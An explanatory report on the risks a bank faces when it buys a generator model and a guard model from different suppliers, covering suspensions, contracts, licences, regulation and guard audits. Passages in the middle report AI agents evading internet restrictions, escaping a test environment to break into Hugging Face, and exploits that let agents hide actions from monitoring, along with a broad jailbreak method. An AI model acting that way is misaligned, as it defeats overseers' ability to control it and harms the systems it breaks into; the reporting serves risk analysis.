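On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own employees. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, reports that the company couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

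A bank usually knows its customers' nationalities, but this wouldn't have helped, because Anthropic made no exceptions for deployers who could check. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking nationality. These might let a supplier keep serving some customers under a similar order.

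In its letter, the government didn't explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials believed they had learned of a bypass, and Mitchell links the order to the models' cybersecurity safeguards. If so, every customer lost the generator because of doubts about the supplier's own safeguards. Even a deployer with an excellent outside guard lost it, because the order covered the models regardless of how customers used them.

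If Fable 5 had been the bank's generator, supplier B's guard would have kept running with nothing to check. The two models in a pair do different jobs, so neither can replace the other. The quickest replacement would probably have come from Anthropic, whose other models stayed available. If B also sold generators, the bank could have switched to one of those, but both models would then have come from B. Either way, the bank would have been using an untested pair.

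If Fable 5 had been the guard, the bank would have had to close its assistant or run the generator unchecked. In the earlier invented example, the generator answers harmfully 2% of the time and the guard misses 32.5% of those answers. At 10,000 answers a day, the generator would write about 3,800 harmful answers in 19 days. About 1,235 of them would reach customers with the guard in place, compared with all 3,800 without it. An open-weight guard on the bank's own machines avoids most of this risk, because its supplier can't switch it off remotely.

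Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after the US Department of Commerce lifted the restrictions. It had already restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations under a separate approval. McCann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that access returned first through Anthropic's own products, with AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry to follow. A bank that rented the model through one of those clouds would have waited longer than one that bought directly from Anthropic. McCann also reports new safeguards and changes to access, so a deployer would have had to retest its guard and generator together before relying on earlier measurements.

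Early reports of such events can be wrong. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) corrected a report that Fable 5 was already back, because Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended on 22 June. A bank that relied on the uncorrected report might have delayed looking for a replacement.

One suspension, even accurately reported, is very weak evidence of how often suspensions happen. If someone had followed ten comparable suppliers for a year and seen only this one, the best estimate would be one suspension per supplier every ten years, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about one every 400 years to more than one every two years. The true uncertainty is greater, because people write about suppliers that had a crisis and rarely count the ones that didn't. The case shows that a bank can lose a generator within hours, but the bank can't use it to estimate a useful probability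 for its risk assessment.

### A contract threatened by a change of owner

Cursor is a programming tool that lets developers choose among several companies' generators. In June 2026, SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for the company that makes it. SpaceX had merged in February with xAI, which makes the Grok models, and Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX wanted a coding product to compete with those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. The purchase put an OpenAI customer under the control of an OpenAI rival.

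SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control, and that it was giving the longest notice the contract provided. It would not supply new models in the meantime.

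OpenAI gave trust as its reason. It wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. This is OpenAI's side of a long dispute with Musk, who had also sued OpenAI.

The cutoff never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended access without setting a new date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement. By then SpaceX had renamed Cursor "Grok Build". Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms. OpenAI didn't explain the reversal. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats some guesses from the news site TechCrunch, such as that OpenAI wanted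 more revenue before its stock-market listing, but notes that nothing confirms them.

Cursor was fairly well protected because it already offered other suppliers' generators. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI accounted for only 5% of the tool's AI traffic, though the company had an interest in playing down the threat (Hart, 2026, *Cursor OpenAI termination ends IDE support November 12*). Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models by connecting their own OpenAI accounts at standard prices (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*).

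The bank has two suppliers but only one generator, so it would lose all its generating capacity if A cancelled. A company that splits its traffic between two generators also has two suppliers, but it would keep some capacity if one of them cancelled. Having several models for the same job protected Cursor.

The length of notice affects whether a deployer can test a replacement. To estimate R for a new generator, the bank would have to read about 10,000 answers, which would take one person 50 working days at 200 answers a day. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, or just over 50 working days. With the same notice, the bank could have finished if it had chosen a replacement immediately. Under the Fable 5 order, it would have had no time to test anything.

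The same dispute could arise if the guard's supplier, B, changed owners. B's guard reads every answer that A's generator writes, so if one of A's rivals bought B, A might worry that the new owner would use those answers to train a competing model. This was part of OpenAI's complaint, since the violation that Hart describes was xAI's use of OpenAI's outputs. A could then object to the bank sending the generator's answers to B, even though neither the bank nor the guard had changed. The bank could show A that the answers never leave its control by running the guard on its own machines.

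A takeover can also change how a product handles competing models. Grok Build has a stated commitment to supporting third-party models, and it includes OpenAI's GPT-6 family. But it now shares an owner and brand with one of the model families it offers. If a model supplier buys the company behind the bank's gateway, the bank should check whether the new owner has changed the default models or made other companies' guards harder to connect.

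### Models that suppliers paused or postponed

In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and using them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) traces the decision to an agent that got around OpenAI's internet restrictions during a training run and reached a public chatbot. A deployer whose assistant uses tools to move money might have feared losing that function.

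For the bank, the pause would have been a warning about the supplier, but probably not an interruption. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and its internal use of the models on 1 October, so the pause seems to have applied to OpenAI's own work and not to customers' access.

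Three days before work resumed, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

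A deployer that had planned to use the new generator would have had to keep its old one. Earlier measurements of the pair's joint failure would still apply, but any known weakness the deployer was counting on the upgrade to fix would remain. If the bank's generator handled investment tips badly, B could improve the guard on that subject without waiting for A's next model. This is one of the clearer benefits of separate suppliers, though A could also update its own guard separately if it had staff to spare.

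Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic postponed the first phase of training its next model until at least January 2027. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that chief executive Dario Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on more capable successors. Existing customers lose nothing, but the models they expect may arrive later.

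The two companies made these decisions separately, so in principle a deployer could turn to one when the other is late. OpenAI said that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it has called for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't fall behind. If the industry adopted such standards, several suppliers might delay their models at the same time. That could be good for safety, but the bank would be less able to fall back on a second supplier's release.

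### Failures in the parts that both models share

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a tool that compresses data sent over the web. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that attackers could use malicious data to run their own code on affected systems. Brotli is used by Envoy, which routes network traffic and forms part of some gateways. The newspaper doesn't report any attack that used the flaw.

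An attacker who controlled the bank's gateway could read every message and deliver the generator's answers regardless of the guard's verdicts. The joint failure rate would then no longer depend on either model, and a pair with R below 1 would be no safer than one model checking itself. The gateway probably also holds the passwords for both suppliers' services, so the bank would have to replace both sets after a break-in.

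Changing the guard's supplier does not fix this problem. The bank could reduce the damage by adding a second check outside the gateway. For instance, the transfer system could refuse any transfer without a valid approval received directly from the guard. An attacker at the gateway could still show customers bad text, but would find it harder to move their money.

The Brotli case also shows poor maintenance. The developers had fixed the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. People who installed only official releases therefore kept the flaw for months. Brotli's developers published updated versions after OpenAI told them about the flaw.

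A guard can go out of date in a similar way. If B stopped updating an open-weight guard, the bank's copy would keep running without any obvious fault, but it would get no training on new kinds of harm. Sangfor's guard needed such training before it could catch most harmful gambling requests. A would probably keep improving its generator, which might start to handle languages or file types that the old guard can't judge.

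Because the bank would still have the guard's weights, it could fine-tune the guard itself or pay another company to do so. If the guard were remote, the bank would depend on B to keep the old version running and probably couldn't repair it. However, a small bank may have nobody who can retrain a guard, even if it has the right to inspect or modify the model.

Download sites are another shared point of failure. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* describes how OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and, in July 2026, broke into Hugging Face, where many deployers download open-weight models. If the bank downloaded its guard and generator from the same site, someone who tampered with that site could alter both. The bank can protect itself by keeping its own copies and comparing each file's digital fingerprint with one that the model's maker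 publishes elsewhere.

Competing suppliers can depend on each other for computing power. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX, which also owns the Grok models, $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres, according to the TechCrunch account that Clubic summarises. If a deployer paired a Claude generator with a guard based on Grok, the suppliers would be strong commercial rivals, but a power failure at those data centres or a dispute over the rent could still affect a pair that seemed independent.

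Before the September pause, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

Outsiders found a problem that OpenAI had missed, which supports having people from another organisation examine a system. It is weaker evidence for buying another organisation's guard, because if the exploit kept actions from reaching the monitor, a different monitor on the same feed would have missed them too. The bank can look for such gaps by checking that its guard judged as many answers as its generator produced, apart from any exceptions the bank has deliberately allowed.

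### Keeping a spare for each model

The bank would be better protected against losing a model if it had spares ready for both the guard and the generator. Suppose each model has a 2% chance of becoming unavailable without useful notice in a given year. The bank needs both models, so without spares it has about a 4% chance of an interruption that year. If each model has an equally reliable spare and all withdrawals are independent, the chance of losing both a model and its spare in the same year is 0.04% for each role, or about 0.08% for the two roles together.

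That calculation assumes the withdrawals are independent, which is also the weakness of multiplying two models' error rates. If one withdrawal in ten also removes the spare, the chance of losing both models for one job is 0.2%, and the total across both jobs is about 0.4%, five times the independent estimate. These percentages are invented, and two withdrawals in one year might not overlap, but the example shows why the bank should ask what could remove a model and its spare together.

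A second American supplier might protect the bank from a contract dispute with the first, but not from a US order that covered both. A different model rented through the same cloud might keep working if the first supplier had a problem, but not if the cloud had an outage. An open-weight model that the bank already keeps on its own machines protects it against more of these events, though the model may perform worse than the one it replaces. A weaker guard may be acceptable if the alternative is to close the assistant or stop checking its answers.

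The bank would have to test the spares before it needed them. Two generators and two guards make four pairs, but people would have to read and mark each generator's answers only once, about 20,000 answers in total.

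## What licences, policies, regulation and audits settle between buyer and supplier

Before the bank can test a guard or keep one as a spare, it has to accept the supplier's terms. Some are written in a licence or contract, and others are built into the guard, because the supplier had to decide what counts as harmful when training it.

### The harm policy that comes with a guard

Llama Guard 3 sorts harmful content into 14 categories. Thirteen come from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and Meta added one for abuse of tools that run code. Qwen3Guard has nine, including one for jailbreaks that applies only to requests. Either list would cover instructions for breaking into a brother's account. But only Llama Guard's has a category for specialised financial, medical and legal advice, so Qwen3Guard might not flag an unsuitable investment recommended by the bank's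 generator.

The lists differ most on politics. The table draws on NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025), the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* and *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a guard that can adapt to different policies.

| Guard | Political content that the published policy treats as harmful |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | False information about elections, including when, where and how to vote |
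| Qwen3Guard | Deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures that risk deceiving the public or causing social harm |
| SingGuard | Political rumours, advocacy of changing or overthrowing a political system, incitement to unrest, distorted accounts of sensitive historical events, attacks on political figures |

An essay in favour of abolishing a monarchy could fall under SingGuard's list, but not under the political categories of the other two.

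A supplier's home country may influence these choices. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) points out that developers work under different laws and that governments can restrict what models produce. It cites Pan and Xu's finding that models developed in China refuse politically sensitive requests substantially more often than others. This research concerns generators, and a model can also refuse many political requests because it tends to refuse requests on any topic.

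*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested several guards on 665 Taiwanese prompts, 532 of them safe. In its strict setting, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 of the safe prompts, 18 of which involved politics. One of those 18 asked for a neutral statement, written as Taiwan's president, on the war in Ukraine and what it means for Taiwan. Qwen3Guard's written definition concerns demonstrable falsehoods, so a buyer who had read only the definition would probably have expected this request to pass.

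The strict setting blocks everything Qwen3Guard labels "controversial", while the loose setting lets it through. Switching to the loose setting cut false refusals by about two thirds but also lowered the guard's F1 score. The Qwen Team trained stricter and more lenient versions of its own models and labelled an example controversial when those versions disagreed, so the label reflects disagreement between models rather than between societies or companies.

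Llama Guard 3 had the opposite problem, missing 58 of the 133 unsafe prompts. About 69% of the missed prompts used a gossipy question format common on Taiwanese forums. Part of the reason is that Chinese isn't among the eight languages Meta trained this guard for.

Chu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 local prompts. The tuned model caught 94% of unsafe prompts, up from 56%, and flagged 0.2% of safe ones, down from 2.6%. A version trained on 1,078 prompts caught 98% of unsafe prompts and flagged 1.7% of safe ones. The test prompts came from the same pool as the training data, so the gains would probably be smaller on other prompts. Still, the bank could use a similar method to replace some of an open-weight guard's judgments with its own.

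### Guards that read the bank's own policy

Writing a policy takes less work than labelling a thousand prompts. According to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), OpenAI's policy-reading guard also outputs its reasoning, so the bank could see how the guard interpreted a rule.

The bank would still depend on OpenAI's training for how the guard interprets the policy. When Chu and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard the policy text that Llama Guard uses, it flagged 7.0% of the safe prompts (about 37), compared with 2.6% (about 14) for Llama Guard. The text may not have suited gpt-oss-safeguard, and the bank might get better results by following OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, which explains how to write policies for it.

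This result bears on the computer scientist John Thickstun's concern, quoted in the Fortune article *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025), that one company's view of safety could become entrenched if the whole industry adopts OpenAI's standards. A guard that accepts any policy partly addresses this concern, because each deployer can write different rules. But if every deployer used the same guard, it would interpret all their rules in the same way.

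Nolan also quotes David Krueger, an AI safety professor, on the risk that attackers can study an open-weight guard. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that determined attackers will probably succeed anyway. His group had stumbled on a method that got past every major developer's safeguards about 95% of the time. He thinks an open guard is useful mainly against less determined people. Most of the bank's customers may fit that description, but an organised fraud ring does not.

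### A licence for a downloaded guard and a contract for a hosted one

The table compares downloading Llama Guard 3 with renting AWS's guard. The AWS terms on notice and liability come from its standard Customer Agreement as of 2025. A large bank could negotiate different terms.

| Term | Llama Guard 3, downloaded | AWS's guard, rented |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Meta's licence and use policy | AWS's agreement and use policy |
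| Notice of changes | Not needed, since the bank's copy stays the same | Usually 12 months before AWS removes a major function or makes an incompatible change to the interface |
| Withdrawal | Meta can end downloads, but existing copies keep working | AWS can discontinue the service or suspend an account |
| Customer data | Meta receives none | AWS processes every message that the bank sends for checking |
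| Liability | Meta supplies the model "as is" | AWS generally limits its liability to the past 12 months' fees |

AWS promises notice of incompatible changes to the interface, but it could retrain the classifier behind that interface without making such a change. The bank's software would keep working while the joint failure rate of its guard and generator changed. The bank should therefore ask for notice of any change that could alter the guard's verdicts, and for time to run the old and new versions together.

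The difference in liability may be small compared with the loss. The bank might pay $50,000 a year for checks and lose $2 million because the guard missed something. Even if AWS were at fault and paid the maximum of $50,000, the bank would bear $1.95 million. With Llama Guard, it would bear the full $2 million. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* also makes the user responsible for deciding whether the model suits the purpose.

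*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) notes that major AI platforms now offer settings under which they retain no customer data or restrict their staff's access to it. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta can't see a downloaded model's inputs or outputs unless the user provides them.

A bank that downloads a guard is still bound by its supplier's conditions. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* gives companies based mainly in the EU no rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which process images as well as text. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page describes Llama Guard 4 as natively multimodal, so a bank with its head office in Frankfurt seems to have no right to run that guard itself. It could run the text-only Llama Guard 3 instead, or be the end user of a product that a company outside the EU had built with Llama Guard 4. The bank's lawyers would have to judge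 whether renting the guard on its own through an interface also makes the bank an end user.

Meta also forbids using Llama to operate critical infrastructure, meaning services that governments consider essential to society and the economy. This rule probably doesn't cover a chat assistant that explains powers of attorney, but a bank that wants Llama Guard to check an agent running a national payment system should ask Meta first.

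Renting Meta's guard from another company adds terms. On NVIDIA's trial service, a user of Llama Guard 4 must comply with NVIDIA's terms for the service, NVIDIA's model licence and Meta's licence. By contrast, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard with a usage policy and the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable. ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on the release, says in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* that the guard can never be withdrawn, although updates could still stop.

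Since Llama 3.1, Meta has required developers who use a Llama model to train another model, even just to generate its training data, to start the new model's name with "Llama" when distributing it. This condition helps explain why a guard's full name often shows which model family it came from.

### Three kinds of independence in IEEE 1012

A contract can establish that A and B are separate companies. The IEEE 1012 standard sets a more detailed test with three parts. Technical independence means that the people checking a system didn't help develop it. Managerial independence means that an organisation separate from the developer decides what to check and how. Financial independence means that someone other than the developer controls the budget, so the developer can't stop an unwelcome check by cutting its funding.

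The bank's pair appears to meet the standard's three conditions, since B's staff didn't build A's generator, the bank and B decide what the guard looks for, and the bank pays for the guard. Ghanem objects that two organisations can meet all three and still license the same model, fine-tune from the same base or train on the same public text, in which case they would share blind spots. The conditions describe who works for whom, which was useful when different organisations meant different people making different mistakes.

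Investments between suppliers complicate financial independence. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, so a bank that rents a Claude generator through AWS and checks it with AWS's guard is buying the guard from one of the generator's investors. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025. In November 2025, Microsoft announced an investment of up to $5 billion in Anthropic and NVIDIA announced one of up to $10 billion, so pairing either company's guard with a Claude generator would also involve a financial link.

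These stakes don't in themselves fail the IEEE test, because the bank still controls the money for the guard. There is also no evidence that any investor has made its guard lenient towards a company it partly owns, and doing so would damage the guard's reputation with every other customer. The stakes matter more for what B, the guard's supplier, might disclose. If B found that A's newest generator handled financial questions badly, a stake in A would give B a reason to keep quiet. The bank can rely less on B's candour by running its own tests of the pair.

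### What the law requires of the bank

The EU's AI Act calls any organisation that uses an AI system in its work a deployer. A bank that builds an assistant from two models and offers it under its own name is probably also the system's provider, and providers have most of the duties under the Act. These duties are heaviest for high-risk systems, such as those that assess whether people are creditworthy. An ordinary chat assistant usually isn't high-risk, so the provider's main duty is to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine.

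If the bank used its assistant to assess loan applications, Article 25 would require a written agreement with B that specifies the information and technical access the bank needs to meet its obligations. The Act exempts suppliers that release components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Meta describes its licence as a bespoke commercial one, so the exemption might not cover Llama Guard. Qwen3Guard is more likely to qualify because it has an Apache licence.

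The Act also requires most makers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. That should help the bank understand A's generator. A guard that only classifies text probably isn't a general-purpose model, so the bank may have to get the same kind of information from B by contract.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks since January 2025, fits the bank's position more closely. It makes the bank fully responsible for meeting its obligations even when a supplier runs the technology. Ghanem likewise concludes that an organisation can't delegate accountability to a model. The bank must keep a register of its contracts for technology services. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must include notice periods, rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and time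 to move elsewhere.

Before signing a contract of that kind, the bank must also consider whether it could easily replace the supplier, and whether it would be relying repeatedly on the same supplier or on closely connected ones. It must weigh alternatives, including different suppliers. Buying the guard from B could count in the bank's favour, unless B rents its machines from A. If the bank downloads a guard and runs it itself, it probably has no continuing service to put in the register, but it also has no right to audit the guard's maker.

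The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned about the same dependence across the financial sector in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report describes the risks of relying on a few suppliers of hardware, cloud services and models, and of firms behaving alike because they use the same models and data. The Board's reports advise authorities and don't bind banks.

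None of these rules requires a bank to buy its guard and generator from separate suppliers. DORA comes closest, but it only permits a multi-supplier strategy. Its concentration test requires the bank to assess whether it could replace a supplier, but not whether two models make the same mistakes, so a bank could satisfy it with two guards that miss exactly the same content.

American state law affects guards mainly by regulating the developers of the largest generators. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. If A relied on its own guard to prevent such a catastrophe, it could have to describe the guard in what it publishes. B's small guard would fall well below the law's computing threshold. The bank's main concerns also fall outside the law, which defines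 a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

### Proof that a guard ran

A right to audit B wouldn't help the bank's customers, who have only the bank's word that a guard checks their answers. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users verify this. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that can certify which program it is running.

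The developer first loads a public program containing the guard into this environment, which computes a fingerprint *m* of the program. The developer's agent can stay secret, but all its messages pass through the program. When the agent answers a question *x* with a response *r*, the program computes

d = Hash(*x*, *r*)

A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The environment signs a document containing *m* and *d*. To check the answer, the user recomputes both values from the public program and the conversation, compares them with those in the document, and verifies the signature.

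Jin and colleagues changed the guard's code 10 times, the signed document 100 times and the answer 100 times, and the check detected every change. The guard and generator took 25–38% longer to run inside the environment than outside it, and each proof added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent.

A valid proof doesn't mean the guard judged correctly. In the same experiments, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, so the other 46% could have come with a valid proof. A dishonest developer could also look for ways to fool the guard, since its code has to be public. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a proof alongside false advice.

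The proof also moves trust to other companies. Jin and colleagues ran their system on AWS, so a user had to trust AWS to certify the program honestly. Llama Guard 3 ran outside the protected environment, on a service that the program contacted over the internet. The proof showed that the program had called that service, but the user had to trust the service to run the right model. The bank could avoid relying on such a service by running an open-weight guard inside the environment, but it would need a larger machine.

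A set of valid proofs can also be incomplete. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, emphasise that a signature does not prove that an event happened as described or that the record is complete. The bank could produce proofs for 9,990 of a day's 10,000 answers, and the proofs would not reveal the ten that skipped the guard. An auditor would still have to compare the number of proofs with an independent count of answers.

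Li and Xia's paper, which is conceptual and tests no system, also suggests how to prepare for a dispute between the bank and B. If the bank's log showed that B's guard had approved a harmful answer but B's log showed that the guard had blocked it, neither log would settle the dispute. The bank could ask B to sign every verdict, together with the guard's version number and a hash of the text. Either side could then show which verdict B had issued for each message.

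### Estimating a hosted guard's errors from outside

Somebody normally has to read the messages to find out whether a guard's verdicts were right. Privacy rules may forbid that, and a hosted guard may return only "safe" or "unsafe", with no score. Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft trained separate models to estimate the probability that a guard's verdict on a message is correct. These models learn from public datasets of messages that people have already labelled, and they need no access to the guard's internals.

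Faulkner and colleagues used 13 datasets and tested each estimator on one it hadn't learned from. They treated three open-weight guards as if they were closed. The best estimators used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in the prompt. A more private version received only a scrambled numerical representation of the text. The table shows average accuracy across the datasets.

| Guard | Guard's verdicts that were correct | Best estimator's accuracy in judging those verdicts | Accuracy using only fingerprints |
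|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 72% |

An estimator that always trusted the guard would get the scores in the first column, so GPT-5.4 added 11 to 26 percentage points. The fingerprints added almost nothing for two of the guards. A bank that can't let a model read its customers' messages would therefore learn little from this method.

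The estimates are better for ranking verdicts than for measuring a guard. For the estimators that gave probabilities, the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy was at least 20 percentage points, so the bank couldn't use them to work out B's miss rate or, in turn, R. It could still use the estimates to choose the least trustworthy verdicts for a second check. Judging by these tests, the best estimators would let it accept 38–52% of all verdicts with no more than 15% of the accepted ones being wrong. The datasets contained many deliberate attacks, so the share it could accept should be higher for ordinary banking questions.

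An estimator also has a supplier and a lineage. If the bank used GPT-5.4 to check gpt-oss-safeguard, both models would come from OpenAI. GPT-5.4 improved on blind trust by 14 points for that guard and 11 for Alibaba's, so sharing a supplier brought no obvious penalty. But three guards are too few to settle the question, and Faulkner and colleagues also found that different estimators sometimes failed in the same places. Before relying on an estimator, the bank should try it on a few hundred of its own messages that people are allowed to read.
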